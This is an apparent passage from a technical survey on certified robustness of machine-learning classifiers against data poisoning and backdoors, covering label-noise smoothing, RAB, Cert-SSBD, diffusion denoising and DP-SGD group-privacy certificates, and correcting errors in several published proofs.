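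On Dogfish, the dog-versus-fish task, the attack needed at most 23 flips per test image to bring the undefended network below 1% accuracy. With $q = 0.0001$, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips and 51.7% at 100 flips, or 5.6% of the 1,800 training labels. Heavier noise gave weaker certificates, probably because a few flips already had a large effect on the classifier.

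On CIFAR-10, when the noise flips a label, it picks one of the other nine at random, and the formula changes accordingly. At $q = 0.012$, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above the 10% expected from guessing up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the 50,000 training labels. On IMDB film reviews, where the features were averages of word vectors, the best certified accuracy at 100 flips was 54%, barely better than always giving the same answer.

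Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier. On MNIST 1/7, its accuracy under attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, so the certificates were not far below its actual robustness.

### Exact certificates without label noise

For a linear classifier on fixed features, the defender can compute the fewest label flips that change a prediction. With two classes, they rank the training labels by how far flipping each one moves the score towards the other class, then flip from the top until the prediction changes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove that this count is exact and extend it to several classes in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their method covers kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. If the similarity is the ordinary inner product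 of the features, the label weights match those in Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier. That classifier can therefore be certified without label noise, and the exact count should be about twice what very light noise can certify.

The same calculation applies to some neural networks, because training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to using a kernel method with a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel. The equivalence is only approximate for networks of finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used it to certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Their CIFAR-10 network took SimCLR features as input and had no nonlinear activation, so it was in effect another linear classifier on fixed features.

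Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified ensembles in which each model trains on a separate part of the data. Earlier certificates for these ensembles assumed that a single flipped label could change a model's vote. They instead calculated how many flips each model withstands and combined the counts. With strong regularization, an ensemble of 10 models withstood a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, while an ensemble of 1,000 models withstood only 173.

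Exact certification of an ordinary training run is much harder. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* writes every gradient step into one large optimization problem. On a dataset of 100 points, with a linear model and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For larger attacks, it gave valid but looser bounds. Each certificate applies only to one random initialization and one order of the training data.

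### Labels on graphs

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using the nodes' features and links. Usually only a small share of the nodes have labels, so each flip matters more. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) gives the first exact label-flipping certificates for these networks, again in the infinite-width limit. Its method searches over all permitted flips and the resulting trained models at once, and can handle at most a few hundred labels.

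Sabanayagam and colleagues tested networks on two classes of the citation dataset Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. Against a single flip, certified accuracy ranged from 79% for the best graph network to 53% for the worst, and a network that ignored the links reached only 23%. Against four flips, no prediction could be certified individually. But when they calculated how many predictions one fixed set of four flips could change in total, they found that over 40% would stay the same for every graph network they compared. Pointwise certificates, which cover one prediction each, can therefore greatly underestimate robustness to any single attack.

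*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) certifies ordinary finite networks by dividing the labels among many models and taking a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one model, so the vote's margin determines how many flips it can withstand. However, each model gets very few labels. On Cora-ML with all seven classes, 80 models had about 10 labels each and the ensemble's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the labels.

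Their solution has each model generate extra training labels from its own share. The model spreads the known labels along links to neighbouring nodes, then trains a network and adds its most confident predictions. This raised the ensemble's accuracy to about 80% without weakening the proof, since no model uses another model's labels. With 80 models, the certificate can cover at most 40 flips. The method also relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, and Gosch and colleagues note that other graphs would need a different way of generating labels.

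## What does noise on the training inputs certify against backdoors?

Label noise does not protect against backdoor attacks, which also put a trigger on some training images. Weber and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the images instead. Their method, RAB, trains up to 1,000 models, each on its own noisy copy of the training set, and takes their majority vote on each test input.

### From vote shares to trigger sizes

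Suppose the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to training image $i$, with $\delta_i = 0$ for the images they leave alone. The length of the attacker's total change to the training set is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the patterns. The general Gaussian argument then guarantees the prediction as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

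With $\sigma = 1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 1.28. If an attacker poisons 100 images equally, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.128 to each, since $\sqrt{100} \times 0.128 = 1.28$. With 400 images, the limit is 0.064 each. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.128 to a single pixel is about 33 of 255 brightness levels. If every pattern has length $s$, the certificate covers just under $(R/s)^2$ images, so doubling the trigger's strength cuts the number of images covered to a quarter.

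Weber and colleagues also derive a bound for uniform noise. It gives no certificate if the attacker changes any pixel by more than the width of the noise, because the noisy versions of the two training sets then no longer overlap. With the same vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of all absolute pixel changes must stay below about half the noise width. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gave larger certified radii.

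### Test noise from a hash

Models trained on noisy images often perform poorly on clean ones. Adding noise to the test image reduces this mismatch, but Weber and colleagues found that drawing independent noise for each vote would weaken the bound. Instead, they hash each trained model's file, which gives a string of digits determined by the file's contents, and use the hash to seed a noise pattern. They store this pattern with the model and add it to every test image the model classifies.

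The pattern depends only on the trained model, so adding it is part of how that model classifies an image. The procedure is still a function of the noisy training set and the test input, so the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. The stored noise does not protect against changes to the test image, because the proof treats that image as fixed.

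### What the certificate compares

RAB's certificate compares two training sets for one fixed test input, which may already contain the trigger. If the patterns added to the training set are smaller than $R$ in total, the vote on this input would have been the same without them. This holds for a trigger of any size on the test input, but it doesn't guarantee the same prediction if the trigger is removed from that input, because the trigger could mislead even a model trained on clean data. Guaranteeing that too requires a joint certificate for the training data and the test input, such as the one in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

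The comparison set also keeps the attacker's labels, because RAB adds no noise to labels. Suppose an attacker puts a faint pattern on 100 pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The comparison set contains the same 100 pictures without the pattern but with the speed limit labels.

This guarantee can still be useful. Without the pattern, nothing in the training data links the trigger to the wrong label, and a model can often tolerate a few wrong labels. But the certificate gives no protection against errors caused by the wrong labels themselves. If an attacker changes only labels, the total pattern size is zero, so every certificate applies, but none shows what the model would have predicted with the original labels.

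Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their system remains vulnerable to label flipping, so their claim that certified predictions match those of a model trained on the clean training set is too broad. The claim is accurate only if the attacker keeps the original labels, as in clean-label backdoors, and alters existing images rather than adding new ones. If the attacker adds images, the comparison set still contains them without the pattern, whereas the original dataset never had them.

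### Results on images

Weber and colleagues tested three triggers, each with a length of 0.1: a single pixel, four pixels, and a faint noise pattern blended over the whole image. The table gives the range of results across the three. The last two columns count only triggered test images on which the attack succeeded against an undefended model, so an undefended model would score 0% in them.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Models | Accuracy without a trigger, undefended → RAB | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
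|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 93% → 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59–61% → 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93–95% → 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

RAB reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, and it certifies between a tenth and a quarter of the images on which the attack had worked. Activation clustering, which discards training images that produce unusual activity inside the network, classified 57–64% of the attacked images correctly on MNIST but only 27–31% on CIFAR-10, and it provides no certificate. Weber and colleagues also trained the models with differential privacy, but this didn't significantly improve certified accuracy.

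The triggers were very faint. A length of 0.1 amounts to changing one pixel by about 25 brightness levels. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the change averages less than one level per pixel.

The training sets were also tiny. Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (about 60 and 50 images) and 1% of ImageNette. This makes it practical to train 1,000 models, but the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning images, and the defender has to trust the pretrained network.

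A given percentage of poisoning is also easier to certify when the training set is small. On MNIST with $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is at most about 1.23, even if all 1,000 models agree. That radius covers at most 151 images with a trigger of length 0.1, which is more than the whole fine-tuning set but only 0.25% of the full 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 24 images, or about 0.05% of the full dataset.

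### Exact votes for nearest neighbours

Weber and colleagues calculate the vote shares exactly, without training any models, for a simple classifier called $K$-nearest neighbours. It finds the $K$ training examples closest to the test input and returns their most common label. When Gaussian noise moves a training example, its squared distance from the test input follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution.

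The algorithm rounds these distances to a fixed number of levels. For each possible count of labels among the $K$ neighbours, it then adds up the probabilities of all the ways that count could arise. The noise on different examples is independent, so the algorithm can build these probabilities one example at a time instead of listing every possible ranking. The running time grows with the square of the number of training examples and exponentially with the number of classes.

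With $K = 3$ and 200 distance levels, certifying one input took about 2.5 seconds, two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. There is also no sampling error, so a finite number of models no longer limits the radius.

The method worked best on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%, and the classifier certified 33–42% of the inputs on which the attack had succeeded. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it certified less than 2%. Distances between raw pixels don't reliably reflect what an image shows, and even the undefended classifier scored only 22% on CIFAR-10.

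### Counting changed values instead

An earlier certificate, in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, covers more kinds of tampering. Its noise acts on the training pixels, training labels and test image together. The noise leaves each value unchanged with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with a random different value. The radius is the number of values the attacker changes, however large each change is, so turning a pixel from black to white counts as one change, as does flipping a label.

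The radii were very small. The experiment used 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel rounded to black or white, and 10,000 two-layer networks. Certified accuracy at two changes was 36%, while always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Even the smallest backdoor with a changed label needs three changes: one pixel in a training image, that image's label, and one pixel in the test image. The paper concludes that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

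*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this radius as loose. RAB certifies many more predictions, but the results aren't directly comparable because its guarantee is narrower. RAB limits the size of the patterns and leaves the attacker's labels in place, while the earlier certificate also covers the labels and the trigger on the test image.

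### Noise fitted to each image

RAB uses the same noise level for every image. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where heavy noise easily changes the prediction, while others could withstand more noise and get a larger certified radius. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a separate noise level for each image. It starts from a common value and adjusts it for each image by gradient ascent to increase an estimate of the certified radius. It then trains the same number of models as RAB and also fits a noise level to each test image.

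The table compares the two methods on clean test images, using models trained on data with a single-pixel trigger. It gives the percentage of images that each method reports as correct at each radius, where the radius is the total change to the training images. Each figure is the best over several starting noise levels.

| Dataset and method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
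| MNIST, RAB | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 55.8 |
| MNIST, Cert-SSBD | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10, RAB | 87.8 | 69.7 | 56.7 | 16.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Cert-SSBD | 86.6 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 26.1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNette, RAB | 94.6 | 74.2 | 52.6 | 14.6 | 0 |
| ImageNette, Cert-SSBD | 95.2 | 86.4 | 72.5 | 32.1 | 5.1 |

These gains are substantial, but the published proof doesn't establish the radii. It assumes a single fixed noise level for the whole training set and the test image, whereas the method uses a different level for each training image. If those levels $\sigma_i$ were fixed in advance, the Gaussian argument would give the condition

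$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|^2}{\sigma_i^2}} < \frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

A pattern on an image with little noise would then use up more of the attacker's budget. Qiao and colleagues instead multiply the right-hand side by the noise level of the test image, although that noise does not affect how well noise hides a pattern in the training set. In one of their examples, an image's noise level rose from 0.25 to 0.311. If the training noise had stayed at 0.25, this increase would inflate the radius by about 24%.

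The method also chooses the noise levels using the poisoned data. Clean data could have produced different levels, so the two noisy training sets could differ in the amount of noise as well as in the images. The proof doesn't account for this. Qiao and colleagues add a step that stores each certified test image and shrinks its region if it overlaps with one that has a different prediction. This step doesn't fix either problem, because the regions are made of test images and the radius measures changes to the training set. They observed no such overlaps in their experiments.

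Their results on triggered images are also hard to interpret. On MNIST, both methods scored about 46% at radius zero. The reported percentages match a test set of 2,115 images, the number of 0s and 1s in MNIST's test set. 46.3% of those images are 0s, the attacker's target class. A model that classified every triggered image as 0 would get this score, but so would a perfectly robust model if the evaluation counted the attacker's label as correct. An attack designed to weaken the defence raised the score to at least 90%, which fits the second explanation better.

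### Denoising the training data

Noise makes training images harder to learn from. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) reduces this problem by using a diffusion model to clean the training images after Gaussian noise is added to each one. A classifier is trained on the cleaned images, the process is repeated with new noise, and the resulting classifiers vote. The proof holds for any processing after the noise, so denoising counts as one more step of training. The radius is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, measured over all the training images together.

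Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at about 15 seconds each, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. The models' accuracy on clean test images ranged from 58% to 92%, depending on the noise level.

The certificate holds only if noise is added to the suspect data before the classifier learns anything from it. The diffusion model must therefore be trained on data the attacker couldn't alter. To improve accuracy, Hong and colleagues also suggest training for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones. This breaks the guarantee, although they state that it still holds, because the starting parameters then depend on poisoned images without noise. Starting from a network pretrained on separate, trusted data avoids this problem.

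In practice, the defence stops many known attacks even with a single training run. In one test, the defender fine-tuned a pretrained network on data poisoned by the Bullseye Polytope attack. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to at most 4%, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%.

Attacks on networks trained from scratch were harder to stop. Witches' Brew, which chooses poison that pushes training in the direction the attacker wants, succeeded 71% of the time without the defence and 10% of the time with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, but that noise also lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 72%. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, rose from 41% without the defence to 67% at $\sigma = 0.1$, but fell to 20% at $\sigma = 0.25$.

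None of these success rates is certified. The attacker could alter 500 images, each by a length of at least 3.5, for a total change of at least about 78. Even with $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 models that all agree, the certified radius at $\alpha = 0.001$ would be only about 3.2. Hong and colleagues acknowledge an extremely large gap between what they can certify and what known attacks achieve. They suggest that either the attacks are weaker than they could be or the certificate is too loose.

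They also restrict their guarantee to attacks that leave the test image unaltered, and say that it doesn't hold for backdoors because the trigger changes the test input. Weber and colleagues interpret a very similar theorem less strictly. The vote on a triggered image would still be the same whether or not the training images contained a small enough pattern, but this doesn't rule out the trigger itself changing the image's classification.

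### Visible triggers, high dimensions and cost

A trigger that covers a tiny area can still be far too large for these certificates. Turning one pixel from black to white in a greyscale image is a change of length 1. The radius of 1.28 from the worked example covers this change in one training image but not in two, where the combined change has length 1.41.

Adding more noise can't easily extend the guarantee to larger triggers. Covering a single black-to-white pixel in 1% of the MNIST training images would require a radius of about 24.5. If 1,000 models all agreed, $\sigma$ would still have to be about 10, which is ten times the full range of pixel values, and the models could learn almost nothing from such images. Weber and colleagues list the restriction to small triggers as a limitation of their method and suggest extending the method to other kinds of image changes.

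Small changes to many pixels can also exceed the certified radius. If an attacker changes each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, the total length of the change is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a radius of $R$ allows only $R/\sqrt{d}$ per value. The whole MNIST training set has about 47 million pixel values, so a radius of 2.5 covers a uniform change of less than a tenth of one brightness level. The barely visible changes that Mehra and colleagues made to CIFAR-10's ship images can add up to a length of about 118.

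This is partly a limit of smoothing itself. The $\ell_p$ norms measure the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, and as $p$ grows, the largest change to any one coordinate counts for more, until $\ell_\infty$ measures only that. Chen and colleagues describe a no-go theorem for $p > 2$. If the defender knows only the vote shares under random noise, the largest certifiable $\ell_p$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $d^{1/p - 1/2}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. For $\ell_\infty$, this rate is $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the MNIST calculation, whatever noise the defender chooses. They argue that the defender needs extra knowledge to get past the limit, such as which training examples are certainly clean.

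The computation needed to train many models also limits the radius, because a smaller ensemble has a lower maximum. Weber and colleagues trained 200 models for ImageNette, which gives a maximum of about $1.8\sigma$, or 0.37 at their noise level of 0.2. That radius covers at most 13 training images with a trigger of length 0.1.

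## When does noise in the gradients amount to a certificate?

Certificates from label noise and image noise each cover only the kind of change that the noise matches. A defender can avoid this restriction by adding noise to the gradients instead. An example's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters should change to fit that example better, and a poisoned example normally affects the model only through its gradients. If training limits the size of every gradient and adds enough noise to mask it, the same certificate covers an attacker who flips a label, adds a large trigger or invents the whole example. The certified radius is therefore measured in training examples.

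### One step of DP-SGD

The standard algorithm of this type is DP-SGD, which researchers developed to protect the privacy of training data. At each step, it draws a random batch $B_t$ that includes every training example independently with probability $\gamma$, the sampling rate. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch and clips it, which means shortening it to length $C$ if it is longer than that. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and updates the parameters $\theta$ with a learning rate $\eta$:

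$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping is needed because an extreme training example could otherwise produce a gradient large enough to overwhelm any fixed amount of noise. When each gradient is clipped to length at most $C$, adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most $C$, or $1/\sigma$ standard deviations of the noise. Changing an example can move the sum by up to $2C$, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another. The choice of $C$ affects the model's accuracy but not the certificate, because the noise scales with $C$.

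A poisoned example also has indirect effects, since it changes the parameters and therefore the later gradients of clean examples. The proof accounts for these effects by comparing training with and without the poisoned example one step at a time. If both versions of a step start from the same parameters, their output distributions are similar, whatever those parameters are. Combining these comparisons over all $T$ steps bounds the total difference.

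Random batches help because the attacker's example is absent from most steps. But with a sampling rate of $\gamma = 0.01$ and 800 steps, the chance that training never draws it is only about 0.03%, so noise is still needed to mask its effect.

### From one changed example to many

Differential privacy usually protects one record at a time. Group privacy extends the guarantee to $k$ records by changing them one after another. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and add at most $\delta$. An algorithm that is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for one example is therefore

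$$(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)\text{-private}$$

for any group of $k$.

This guarantee weakens quickly with each added change. In the earlier two-class example with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one change could raise the losing class from 10% of the vote to 27%, and a second could raise it to 74%. A vote share of $p = 0.9$ therefore certifies only one change, and even $p = 0.999$ certifies only six. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $k = 10$, the group's $\delta$ is about 2.2. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the inequality then holds for any algorithm, private or not.

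Ganesh (2024) reports in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* that, for 2,000 steps with $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a widely available privacy calculator gave an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. This happened because the rule required a $\delta$ for single examples that was too small for the software to handle reliably.

A defender can compensate with more noise, but this lowers the model's accuracy. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with enough noise to protect whole groups. For groups larger than about 32, its baseline accounting method required so much noise that accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

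### What a single private model guarantees

A defender who trains only one private model still gets a guarantee, but it concerns the attacker's average success and does not certify any prediction. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the attacker a cost that falls as the attack succeeds, such as the squared distance between the trained parameters and the ones the attacker wants. Let $J(D)$ be the expected cost over the randomness of training on dataset $D$. If the cost is never negative and $\delta = 0$, then for any poisoned dataset $D'$ with at most $k$ changes,

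$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The cost can also be 1 if the model classifies a chosen image correctly and 0 otherwise, which makes $J$ the probability of a correct prediction. Suppose this probability is 95% on clean data and $\varepsilon = 1$. After one change it is at least 35%, but after ten the lower bound is only 0.004%, which is too low to be useful. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound after ten changes would be 35%.

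By the same theorem, an attacker needs at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\tau$ changes to divide the expected cost by $\tau$. Halving it therefore takes at least seven changes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but may take only one at $\varepsilon = 1$. A positive $\delta$ weakens the guarantee further, because a finite number of changes might then reduce the cost to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a starting cost of half its maximum, the bound reaches zero at 12 changes.

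Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners that add noise to the training objective or to the final parameters. The attacks worked when they could poison enough examples, but did less damage than the theorem allows. Differential privacy may therefore protect better than the theorem guarantees, although stronger attacks could narrow the gap.

This guarantee requires only one training run and applies to the model that the developer deploys. However, it averages over all the models that training could have produced, so a user who receives one of them can't tell whether the attacker changed its prediction for a particular input.

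### Certifying one prediction

To certify a prediction, the defender trains many models with DP-SGD on the same dataset, using new batches and noise each time, and estimates each class's share of the models' votes. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) were the first to turn differentially private training into pointwise certificates. They also analysed a variant that averages the models' class probabilities instead of counting votes.

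They used Rényi differential privacy, which describes the difference between two output distributions in more detail than a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. For a chosen order $\alpha > 1$, it bounds the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \int Q(z)\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^\alpha dz.$$

A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under $P$ than under $Q$. The bounds for successive training steps simply add up, which suits an algorithm with thousands of steps. If the total is $\varepsilon$ for the permitted number of changes, a class with vote share $p$ on one dataset and $p'$ on the other satisfies

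$$p \le \left(e^\varepsilon p'\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The defender can try many orders and keep the one that gives the best certificate.

A generic group rule would lose much of this precision. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) treats a whole client as the protected unit and uses a rule that divides $\alpha$ by $2^k$ and multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $3^k$ when $k$ clients change. For five clients, $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of 243.

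Liu and colleagues instead derived a group bound specifically for DP-SGD. If each example is sampled with probability $\gamma$, a batch contains at least one of $r$ changed examples with probability $1-(1-\gamma)^r$, so they treated the group as a single example with this higher sampling rate. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported certificates that cover more than twice as many poisoned examples as those from earlier methods.

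### An error in the group bound

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found a mistake in this derivation. Liu and colleagues assumed that the whole group could move a step's gradient sum by at most one clipping limit. This bound holds for one example, but if several changed examples appear in the same batch, their clipped gradients can all point the same way, so $r$ examples can move the sum by up to $r$ clipping limits.

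The mistake understates the privacy loss, so the certified radii can be too large. The numerical effect may be modest when the changed examples rarely share a batch. With $r = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, about 9.6% of batches contain at least one changed example and only 0.4% contain two or more. But the proof must also cover batches with two or more, and the published comparison with earlier methods needs recalculating.

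The corrected bound keeps the sampling rate $1-(1-\gamma)^r$ but replaces the noise multiplier $\sigma$ with $\sigma/r$. This is valid but very cautious, because with ten changed examples, it treats every batch that contains any of them as if it contained all ten.

### Using the full privacy profile

An exact calculation weights each possible number of changed examples in a batch by its probability. If the attacker adds $k$ examples and each independently enters a batch with probability $\gamma$, the number in the batch follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, the noisy gradient sum is a mixture of Gaussians shifted by $0, 1, 2, \ldots, k$ times the clipping limit. Ganesh used these mixtures to compute tight group guarantees without the numerical problems of the generic rule.

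*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) also analyses random batches and groups jointly. In an MNIST experiment that protected pairs of examples, the joint analysis allowed significantly more training epochs than the generic group rule for the same privacy guarantee.

The primal-dual paper applies this analysis to certificates. For a given set of changes, let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the privacy profile, the smallest valid $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. Rearranging the privacy inequality shows that a top class with vote share $p_A$ keeps at least

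$$\max_\varepsilon\; e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_A - \delta(\varepsilon)\right)$$

of the vote after the attack. Every value of $\varepsilon$ gives a valid bound, including negative ones, so the defender can use the best. Applying the same argument to all classes except the runner-up shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most

$$1 - \max_\varepsilon\; e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_B - \delta(\varepsilon)\right).$$

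If the first number is larger than the second, no attack of this type can change the prediction.

For a radius of $R$, the attacker could add $R$ examples, remove $R$, or do some of each. The method computes a separate profile for each of these $R+1$ combinations and checks them all. This gives larger certificates than a single profile covering every combination. The method combines the steps numerically to get the profile for a complete training run.

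The paper fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with $\sigma = 3$, $C = 1$ and an average batch size of 128. Its main results are for models fine-tuned for 8 epochs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new accounting gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi method. As with RAB, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

Batch normalization layers normally rescale each example's activations using averages over the whole batch, so one example could influence the gradients of others in a way that clipping doesn't limit. The paper's network therefore used frozen batch normalization layers with the averages from pretraining.

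The calculation is the best possible if an observer can see the parameters after every step. A vote depends only on the finished models, which reveal less, so the predictions may be more robust than the certificate shows.

### How many examples does this cover?

A rough formula shows how the settings affect the radius. If an attacker adds $R$ examples, an average batch contains $\gamma R$ of them, which can move the gradient sum by $\gamma R/\sigma$ standard deviations. Over $T$ steps, these shifts can all add up in the same direction, while the independent noise grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The total shift is therefore about $\gamma R\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ standard deviations. Setting this equal to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as in the basic smoothing argument, gives

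$$R \approx \frac{\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt{T}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is an approximation, not a certificate. It relies on the primal-dual paper's observation that, when $\sigma/\gamma$ is large, a step with random batches behaves much like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$. The table gives estimated numbers of additions or removals for two classes. Its last row uses the paper's CIFAR-10 settings.

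| $\sigma$ | $\gamma$ | Steps $T$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 800 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.00256 | 3,125 | 5.3 | 27 | 49 |

An estimate of 4.5 means four added or removed examples, or two altered ones, since each alteration counts as one removal and one addition. The estimate is still somewhat optimistic at $\sigma = 1$, because a poisoned example then causes a few large shifts instead of many tiny ones, and these are harder for the noise to mask. Allowing for this reduces the estimate of 4.5 to between 3 and 4, and the estimate of 1.3 to about 1.

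The size of the certificate also depends on the accounting method. Under the same approximation, the training run in the last row has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With $p = 0.9$, the generic group rule would certify only about 10 changes for this run, while the Gaussian estimate gives 27.

These numbers are small compared with the dataset. Even if 1,000 models all agreed, the last row's settings would certify only about 52 additions or removals, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10. Longer training reduces the radius, because each poisoned example gets more chances to influence the model. With the same batch size and number of epochs, four times as much data doubles the number of certified changes, so the certified percentage of the dataset halves.

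### Gradient noise as a practical defence

Clipping and noise can also stop known attacks at levels too weak for a certificate. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, often in a different direction. They called any defence that reduces these differences gradient shaping and tested DP-SGD as one example. (Hong also led the later work on diffusion denoising.)

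The first experiment used a feature-collision attack with a single poisoned example. On a dataset of customer purchases, the attack succeeded against 47% of its targets when the defender retrained a logistic regression model normally. Gradient clipping alone reduced this to 9.3%, and the best combination of clipping and noise reduced it to 9.0%. On CIFAR-10, tight clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. With noise added, the success rate was still 21%, but the accuracy loss was 15%.

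These results support the objection that clipping provides most of the protection, as does an experiment with randomly flipped labels. The defender trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats, with poisoned examples equal to 40% of the clean data. The attack reduced accuracy by 2.8% without a defence and by 1.1% with clipping. Adding noise made the defence less effective.

Clipping is much less effective when the attacker can use several poisoned examples, because their shortened gradients can still add up. On the purchase data, such attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit tested, although the average number of poisoned examples they needed rose from about 1 to about 5. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the number needed to about 28. But the model also lost about 75% of its accuracy, which would make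 the defence useless in practice.

Neither clipping nor noise stopped a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which aims to reduce overall accuracy. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, the attack lowered accuracy by 18% for an undefended model and by 22% for a model trained with tight clipping. It added thousands of copies of one coat image and a few hundred copies of two dress images. Hong and colleagues consider such data unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would catch it, but the attack shows how an attacker can get around a limit on each example's gradient by adding many examples.

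The noise in the successful single-example defence was also far too weak for a certificate. The noise multiplier was 0.01, so one clipped gradient could be 100 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. Clipping without noise gives no useful certificate either, since one example could still change the result of almost every training run.

To reduce the loss of accuracy, Hong and colleagues propose scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, because gradients shrink as a model learns while DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise. An attacker would have to poison a large share of the data to change that average much. However, the amount of noise would then depend on the training data, and they acknowledge that the privacy guarantee would no longer hold. A certificate based on that guarantee would fail too.

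## Does adding noise certify more than splitting the training data?

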